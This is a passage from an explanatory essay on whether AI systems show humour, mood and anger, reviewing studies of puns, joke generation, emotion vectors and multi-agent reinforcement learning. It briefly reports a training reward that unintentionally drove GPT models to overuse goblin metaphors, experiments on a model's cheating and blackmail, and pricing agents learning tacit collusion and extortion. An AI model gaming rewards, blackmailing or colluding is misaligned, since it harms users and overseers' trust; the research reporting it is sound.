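Narad and colleagues also found that models got better at explaining jokes without being trained on that task. DeepSeek-V3's explanations covered 40% of the hardest facts. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by reinforcement learning on scientific and mathematical problems, covered 51%, the same as a related model with broader training. Explaining a joke seems to depend partly on a general ability to try out interpretations and discard those that don't fit. But a model still has to learn some facts, such as that people call politicians weasels, from human writing.

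### Spoiled puns

A model trained on thousands of puns may recognise the usual form of a pun without checking whether the double meaning works. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, tested an early ChatGPT on 25 jokes that it often told, and it explained 23 of them correctly. The researchers then removed the wordplay from 19 of the jokes but kept the question-and-answer format and the odd subject, such as a scarecrow that wins an award. ChatGPT still called about half of them jokes. When they kept the wordplay but rewrote each joke as a single plain sentence, ChatGPT failed to recognise about half. The format thus affected its answers about as much as the wordplay did. However, ChatGPT rejected every sentence that had lost both the wordplay and either the format or the odd subject.

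Zangari and Marcuzzo spoiled 200 puns more systematically and gave them to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. In a pun on "dragon" and "drag on", for example, they replaced "dragon" with a synonym ("wyvern"), a synonym of "drag on" ("prolong"), similar-sounding nonsense ("brag gone") or a random word ("tick"). GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the similar-sounding versions and no more than 59% of any kind. All the models were right about ordinary sentences at least 80% of the time, so they were not just labelling every sentence a pun.

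Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models corrected "brag gone" much as a generous reader might correct a botched pun, but that can't explain why the models also accepted so many random words. The researchers had native English speakers examine 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the sentence did not support a meaning that the model had claimed to find, and in 50, the two words it had paired did not sound or look enough alike. Language models receive text as tokens, without sound, which may make it hard for them to judge whether words sound similar.

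Familiar openings also misled the models. In one standard collection of puns, 171 of the 173 test sentences with patterns such as "Old bankers never die, they just..." were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo made a new collection in which half were not, including "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." The share of sentences the models called puns that actually were puns fell by 15 to 21 percentage points. GPT-5 made a similar mistake with pictures when it gave the textbook answer to illusions that researchers had altered.

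Later evidence on puns is thinner, and it does not show whether the leading models of late 2026 still accept spoiled ones. *Words at Play* (2026) tested models that process speech on lines such as "Dentists don't like a hard day at the orifice." Some did as well as people on some of the tasks, but they were much worse at working out the intended second word. People tended to miss puns that were there, which is the opposite of the mistake Zangari and Marcuzzo found in models.

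### Agreeing about what is funny

Someone can understand a joke without finding it funny. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models' tastes with people's using Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card available. Five leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 4,947 rounds that people had already played online, each with ten cards to choose from. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

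The models chose the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would match the player's choice 10% of the time, and choosing whichever card is generally most popular would match it 19% of the time. The low scores partly reflect how much people's tastes differ, though the data don't measure how often two people would agree. Pairs of models agreed more often, 21% to 45% of the time, so the models had something in common that they did not share with the players.

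Some of what they shared had little to do with jokes. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the models also chose cards about bodily functions far more often than people did. Fettach and colleagues tested how far such habits could explain the choices by fitting a formula that ignored the sentence to be completed. If *x*ₖ records the position and topics of card *k*, and β holds the weights fitted to one model's past choices, the predicted probability of card *k* is

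*p*(*k*) = exp(*x*ₖ · β) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ · β).

The formula predicted 36% of Grok's choices, 24% of Claude's and 17% of GPT's. A joke in this game depends on how the card fits the sentence, so a choice that can be predicted without the sentence is poor evidence of a sense of humour. However, Grok chose the same card both times in 63% of rounds despite the shuffling, so the formula leaves much of its behaviour unexplained.

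*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) found a similar mismatch in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give comic answers to a prompt. Models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's, and the models gave high marks to answers unrelated to the prompt. The paper attributes this to a distinctive, non-humanlike sense of humour. The cause might equally be a tendency to find merit in anything presented as a joke, as with the spoiled puns.

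### Making jokes

Models can write jokes that people find funny even if their judgement of humour is unreliable. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public the same comic tasks, such as inventing a funny meaning for an acronym. According to Techno-Science's *Laughter, the essence of humanity?*, 105 people wrote 945 jokes and ChatGPT wrote 180. DailyAI's *AI jokes* reports that 200 other people each rated 54 jokes from 0 to 6. The raters did not know which jokes ChatGPT had written, and nearly 70% of them found ChatGPT's funnier.

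Most people are not comedians, so Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT with the professional writers at The Onion, a satirical newspaper. They showed ChatGPT some Onion headlines and asked for 20 new ones. GovTech reports that 48.8% of the students who rated the headlines preferred The Onion's and 36.9% preferred ChatGPT's, while the study's abstract describes the two as equally funny. Either way, this was a strong result for a model that is now several generations old, although the tasks called for one-liners, not a story or a conversation.

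Gorenz concluded that a person or system can tell a good joke without feeling the pleasure of one. This assumes that ChatGPT feels no such pleasure, which the study did not test. The study did show that people's ratings of a joke are not evidence of any reaction its author has.

Newer models may well be funnier, but some of the evidence comes from machine judges. *HumorGen* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 to compare jokes by 15 models about 50 news headlines. GPT-5 came first, winning 605 of its 699 comparisons. Since models can judge humour differently from people, this ranking is weaker evidence than a blind test with human raters.

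A single good joke also doesn't show whether a model can produce a variety of jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, starting a new conversation each time, and got 1,008 jokes. More than 90% were versions of the same 25, and four of those made up about half the total. The joke about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times. All 25 were already on the internet. When ChatGPT departed from them, it sometimes combined two jokes into nonsense. In one example, a man put his money in a blender, instead of his watch as in the original, because "he wanted to make time fly".

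Later papers still report this repetition. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) describes "lazy pun generation", in which models keep reusing the same pun words. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that jokes from ordinary prompts clustered around a few subjects, including skeletons and atoms, which were both on the 2023 list. Having the model write as a wide range of invented characters produced more variety. *Creative Priming*, published in November 2026, prints sample answers to a request for a dad joke. Two of them open with questions from the 2023 list, asking why skeletons don't fight and why the coffee went to the police. None of these papers repeated the original count, so they don't show whether 25 jokes would still cover 90% of the answers.

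Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people also mostly retell jokes they have heard. Because every request began a new conversation, ChatGPT had no record of telling the scarecrow joke before. A person with no memory of telling it might repeat it too. The repetition is good evidence that the jokes came from human text, but little evidence about amusement. To test for amusement, an experimenter would have to tell a model the same joke several times within one conversation and see whether its response changed.

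### Looking for amusement

Very little research has looked for amusement itself. Programs that detect jokes can be extremely accurate, but as *Jokes Aside* (2026) notes, they do not help to confirm or refute theories of how humour works. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) comes closer. It steered Llama-2-chat, an early chatbot from Meta, towards humour and used another language model to classify the replies as humorous or not. This tests whether steering makes a model write in a joking style, but not how the model responds to other people's jokes. A model could joke in every reply without being able to tell a good pun from a spoiled one.

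Claude's emotion vectors are a better starting point. Sofroniew and colleagues found one for "amused", but their experiments on cheating and blackmail tested other emotions. They derived the vector from stories about amused characters, so it might respond to any description of people laughing, even if nothing in the text is funny.

The spoiled puns would make a good test of that vector. Researchers could measure its activity after "dragon" and after each of the four replacements. If it responded equally to "dragon" and "tick", it would be tracking surprise, since "tick" is also an unlikely ending. If it responded to "brag gone" as well, it might be tracking the familiar form of a pun. A response to "dragon" alone would be evidence that the model represents the joke as amusing, though perhaps only to the reader. To test for amusement in the sense used here, they would then have to check whether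 the pun changed the model's behaviour on an unrelated task, and whether suppressing the vector removed the change.

Models do sometimes joke when nobody has asked them to, and in one case the developer traced the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in training it OpenAI had unintentionally given especially high rewards to metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained

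(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as the average response in other modes. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to those other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

The reward had made the model more likely to use creature metaphors in general, and nothing suggests that it used them in response to something funny. Users could easily have taken a goblin in a programming answer as a sign of playfulness. An unprompted joke is therefore no better evidence of amusement than a requested one.

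### Which route the evidence fits

Imitation explains most of what language models do with jokes. The jokes ChatGPT repeated most were existing human jokes, and the models in the pun tests relied heavily on the patterns that human jokes follow. Training to predict human text also rewards some understanding of humour, because that text includes people's replies to jokes, which are often a groan or a better pun. Joke explanations improved after training on mathematics, which is the main sign of something beyond imitation, though it concerns reasoning more than humour.

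Post-training has shaped how models joke, as the goblins show, and may also have narrowed the range of their jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that ChatGPT had memorised the jokes it repeated most during the training stage in which people rated its answers. Zangari and Marcuzzo similarly suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them accept spoiled puns. Neither study checked this by comparing a chatbot with its base model. If a thousand jokes from the base model were far more varied than a thousand from the chatbot, post-training would be the likely cause of the repetition.

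Nearly all this research also uses human judgement as the standard. Readers and editors decide which captions are good, players decide which card is funniest, and human raters score the jokes. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) found that a small amount of training on human preferences brought models to expert level at ranking captions. A model that does well on such tests has learned what amuses people. If a machine found different things funny, these tests would count its choices as mistakes, so they could not detect amusement that arose independently of people.

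Human children laugh during play before they understand jokes. Language models learned jokes from people who already laughed, without first going through this stage themselves.

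## Systems trained without human text

Some AI systems are trained without any human behaviour to copy, so imitation cannot explain any human-like traits they develop. They include agents that learn a game from points alone and programs that learn to set prices. Vision networks trained only on pictures are a weaker test because people took the pictures.

Even if an agent has not learned by imitating people, its developers may have built in much of an emotion without naming it, because they decide what earns reward and which actions the agent can take. They may also use an emotion word for behaviour that can be explained without it.

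### Emotions by design and by training

Many agents learn by *Q-learning*. They keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and adjust it after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected.

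*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviewed 52 papers on agents with emotions. In nearly all of them, the designers had attached emotion words to quantities in the system, so that "happiness" might mean a positive prediction error. Different designers defined anger as slow progress, as falling reward, or as hunger combined with homesickness and plenty of energy. One system counted an agent as angry when it cooperated and others did not, which is closer to what angers people. The practice continues in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), which defines an agent's "stress" as a measure of its recent unexpected failures.

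Moerland and colleagues found only two projects in which training produced the emotional connections and the researchers named them afterwards. In one, a robot learned how signals such as pain, progress and novelty should adjust its navigation. One of its two learned units responded to progress and control by speeding the robot up, so the researchers called it "happy". The other responded to pain and novelty by slowing the robot down, so they called it "fear". The robot learned these connections, but the researchers had supplied the pain and novelty signals.

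The other project evolved extra reward signals for agents using genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly varies formulas and keeps the ones that work best. According to *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), these signals improved performance on several tasks and resembled dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion, such as valence, novelty and the ability to cope. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) objects that such signals are standard learning heuristics under new names, and that the resulting reward functions work only in the setting where the agent learned them. The first part of the objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the task-demand route predicts that human appraisals and good heuristics will coincide. But nearly any learner could use a signal for novelty, and none of these signals was specific to anger or amusement.

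In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024) looked for emotions in an agent that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They recorded its rewards and its predictions of future reward over stretches of 20 steps, compressed these records with a separate network, and sorted them into eight groups with a statistical method. They then compared the groups with a table of emotions drawn up in advance, in which, for example, steady rewards with a sharp fall in predictions meant fear and a milder fall meant anger. The groups matched seven entries, including fear, optimism and a neutral state, but none matched anger.

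The patterns came from the agent's experience, but any system that tries to land a spacecraft will have periods when its prospects suddenly worsen. To show that the agent had something like fear, the researchers would need to find that the pattern changed how it processed information or acted, beyond what the danger required.

### Mood as a measure of momentum

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood tracks whether rewards are getting better or worse. Its example is an animal learning which trees bear the most fruit. Sunshine increases the fruit on every tree at once, so learning about each tree separately is inefficient. If the first few pleasant surprises put the animal in a good mood, and the mood makes later fruit seem better than it is, the animal will raise its expectations faster.

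*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out a mathematical version. If μ is the current mood, between −1 and 1, a reward *r* feels like

*r* · *f*^μ,

where *f* sets how strongly mood colours rewards. The mood then changes to

tanh[μ + η(*r* − *Q* − μ)],

where *Q* is the expected reward, η sets how quickly mood changes, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose the animal expects 1 unit of fruit from every tree, but each tree now has 1.5. Let *f* = 2, η = 0.3 and the learning rate α = 0.2, and suppose the animal's mood starts neutral. At the first tree, the animal raises its expectation for that tree to 1.10, and its mood rises to 0.15. At the second, 1.5 units feel like 1.66, so it raises its expectation to 1.13. By the fourth tree, its mood is 0.31, the fruit feels like 1.86 units, and the new expectation is 1.17. Without mood, it would have raised each expectation only to 1.10.

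When rewards stop being surprising, mood returns to neutral, even if fruit is still plentiful. Eldar and colleagues cite a smartphone experiment in which the happiness of 18,420 people depended on whether they did better than expected, not on how much they had won overall. If mood biases the perception of rewards too strongly, expectations overshoot and disappointment follows, which Eldar and colleagues suggest could help explain the mood swings of bipolar disorder. The theory may need refining, because *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports a task in which people's happiness followed what they were learning about their surroundings, not the size of their rewards.

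This account doesn't require a body or a human upbringing. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) makes a related argument about an animal deciding whether to approach something that might help or kill it. The paper shows that two changeable dispositions, expectation and preparedness, are enough for the animal to make the best possible decisions. Mood-like variables are therefore a plausible product of training, but they may not be necessary, because a network with more capacity might track conditions in its environment directly.

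Researchers have shown that deliberately adding mood-like variables to agents can be useful. *The pursuit of happiness*, for example, found that agents learned faster in many environments when their rewards depended on prior expectations and comparisons. Clear examples of moods in agents not designed to have them are hard to find.

The closest example is probably an experiment on depression. Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to cross a room to a goal, with small bonuses to collect and a hazard to avoid. In some agents, they made every connection continually weaken in proportion to its strength. These agents still reached the goal but collected about one bonus per attempt, while the others collected almost two. They also gave less weight to distant rewards, although all the agents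 had the same discount factor (γ), and were deterred by the hazard at a greater distance. When Chalmers and colleagues stopped the weakening, the agents recovered after a period of relearning.

Nobody had specified those behaviours. But the weakening stayed the same however well things were going, so it was not a mood in the sense used by Eldar and colleagues. In a simpler room with only the goal, the weakened agents did slightly better than the others. Limited capacity seems to explain the behaviours better than low mood does.

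A direct test would place agents with memory in two kinds of world, one in which the trees' yields rise and fall together and one in which they vary independently. Researchers could look inside the agents for a running average of recent surprises and change it to see whether the agents valued an unrelated reward differently. If mood is a response to the task, it should appear mainly in the first world.

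### Predicting people's feelings from pictures

Vision networks contain a surprising amount of information about how pictures make people feel. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 of them on two sets of pictures that people had rated. People rated the 900 photographs in the first set for arousal, valence and beauty, and the pictures in the second for beauty alone. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each network's activations, leaving out one picture at a time, and used the probe to predict that picture's average rating.

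If *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and *r*ₛ is the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the participants, corrected for splitting the group, the share of predictable variation that a network accounts for is

*r*² / *r*ₛ².

For arousal, the average network trained to recognise objects had a correlation of 0.688, and *r*ₛ was 0.963, which gives about 51%. The best network trained without captions averaged 73% across the ratings. Networks with random weights always did worse than their trained versions. Networks trained without labels did as well as those trained on labelled objects, so the information did not come from the labels.

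CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, reached 87%. Conwell and colleagues point out that its captions probably included words such as "beautiful", so imitation may explain part of its lead over the other networks. CLIP had also seen far more pictures than most of them.

Being able to predict people's reactions from a network's activations does not show that the network finds a sunset pleasant. Conwell and colleagues call the networks "affectless". The network distinguishes sunsets from wounds, but the link from that distinction to people's reactions comes from the probe, which the researchers fitted to human ratings. Reversing the sign of every weight in the probe would predict the tastes of an imaginary species with exactly opposite preferences equally well. The network would be the same, so its activations alone do not favour either set of tastes.

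A preference would have to influence what a system does. Some of the simulated agents raised like chicks came to approach one object, but their reward for novelty could explain that. To look for affect, researchers would need an agent that chooses what to look at, has no reward based on human ratings, and still seeks out or avoids the same kinds of pictures as people.

### Learning to punish

Anger is easier to look for in groups, because it is a response to how others behave. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents that each tried to maximise their own reward. In one game, two agents gathered fruit and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. The designers gave the agents the beam but did not reward them for using it. The agents came into conflict as they competed for the fruit. This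 kind of aggression is not yet anger, because removing a rival leaves more fruit, which gives an agent a reason to fire even if the rival has done nothing wrong.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied punishment for breaking rules. Their agents saw only pixels and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry, a delay that made the cause hard to discover. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others. Every agent had a punishing beam, with these effects:

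| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Loses 20 points | Loses 35 points |
| Marked for breaking a taboo | Gains 15 points overall | Loses 35 points and the mark |

Agents learned to avoid the taboo berry and to punish violations, and they benefited from the rule. They learned both behaviours faster and more reliably when a harmless berry was also taboo, apparently because the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing.

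The designers supplied the beam, the marks and a reward for punishing, so the agents had to learn only when and how to earn that reward. The offence also harmed only the agent that ate the berry. The behaviour therefore resembles bounty hunting more than resentment. Human bystanders sometimes punish too, and *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found that punishment by third parties produced more cooperation among learning agents than punishment by victims, and that using both produced the most.

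### Retaliation without a punishing action

Pricing programs are a better test in one respect, because they can only set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs compete for customers, with profit as the reward. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second program cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

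This looks like a threat that deters both programs from undercutting each other. The simplest such threat is the *grim trigger* strategy, in which a firm charges the high price as long as every firm did so in the previous period, and otherwise charges the competitive price forever. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning can produce this strategy under certain conditions. Suppose a firm earns 10 per period at the high price, 15 in the period when it undercuts its rival, and 6 per period at the competitive price. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, keeping to the high price is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, while undercutting is worth 15 + 0.95 × 6/(1 − 0.95) = 129.

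Researchers disagree about whether the programs learn to punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes earlier work in which strategies that were not punishment schemes produced the same sequence of cuts and recoveries. Programs that cannot punish can also end up with high prices, and correlated errors in two programs' estimates can keep prices high without any threat. To settle this, researchers would have to check every possible departure from the agreed price. They have done so for two prices, but with 15 there are too many cases.

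*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a different learning method and found punishment followed by recovery in every run it kept. But it had excluded the runs in which undercutting was profitable, which were the runs where punishment was absent or too weak. The result therefore shows that the pattern is not a product of averaging, but it does not show how often training produces it.

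Agents in the *iterated prisoner's dilemma* do not have a punishing action either. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games. Half the games were against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and the agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

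Weis and colleagues traced how the agents learned to cooperate. Training against varied opponents taught an agent to adapt within a game. This made the agent vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the opponent makes cooperation the agent's best response while keeping more than its own share of the reward. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against other learners, or were told who their opponent was, ended up defecting.

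Reciprocity can also emerge from simpler learning. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish learners reached *generous tit-for-tat* when some learned faster than others. A player using this strategy repays cooperation with cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. If two such players each forgive a third of the time, one accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average, rather than the endless retaliation that would follow without forgiveness.

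### How much of this is anger

The learned behaviour matches some parts of the functional description of anger:

| | Berry game | Pricing programs | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing action supplied | Yes | No | No |
| Triggered by harm to the agent | No | Yes, by undercutting | Yes in tit-for-tat; extortion needs no provocation |
| Depends on the offender's gain or intention | No, all marks look alike | No, the programs respond only to prices | Not tested |
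| Directed at the offender | Yes | Only because there is one rival | Only because there is one opponent |
| Leads to better treatment | Agents learn to keep the rule | Disputed | Yes, both come to cooperate |
| Ends when the matter is settled | Yes, the mark disappears | Prices recover | Yes in generous tit-for-tat |

Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma is perhaps the most relevant result. The recalibration theory describes anger as pressure on others to treat us better, and these agents learned to apply such pressure without human examples or a special action for it. But unlike an angry person, who is responding to a slight, an extorting agent will exploit anyone who gives way.

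The results also bear on Yudkowsky's argument that an AI without human instincts would retaliate only as a calculated tactic. A trained agent can fire its beam without calculating anything, because training has made firing more likely in certain situations. If the researchers stopped both the training and the reward, the agent should go on punishing for no benefit. This is a disposition, though a much narrower one than anger. The experiments mainly measured agents' actions and the rewards they received, so they give little evidence of an internal state that lasts and affects other decisions.

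A stronger experiment would put several agents in a world where they repeatedly help one another, with no beam or marks. An agent could respond to bad treatment only by ordinary means, such as refusing help or blocking a path. The researchers would separately vary the harm to the victim, the gain to the offender, and whether the act was accidental. If the agents had learned something like human anger, they would retaliate more when an offender deliberately caused great harm for little gain, and agents with more to offer would be easier to provoke.

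The researchers could then probe for a state that tracked mistreatment by a particular partner, and strengthen it while the agent was doing something else. They would need a comparison group of agents whose partners never changed their behaviour under pressure. Anger would be useless to those agents, so they should not develop it if anger arises from the demands of the task.

A similar experiment could look for laughter, which on Byrnes's theory began as a signal that a fight is not serious. The agents would practise fighting, with a heavy penalty for real injuries, and each could make a sound to which the designers had given no meaning. The sound would serve the same purpose as laughter if agents came to make it after a startling but harmless blow, and their partners then kept playing instead of fighting in earnest.
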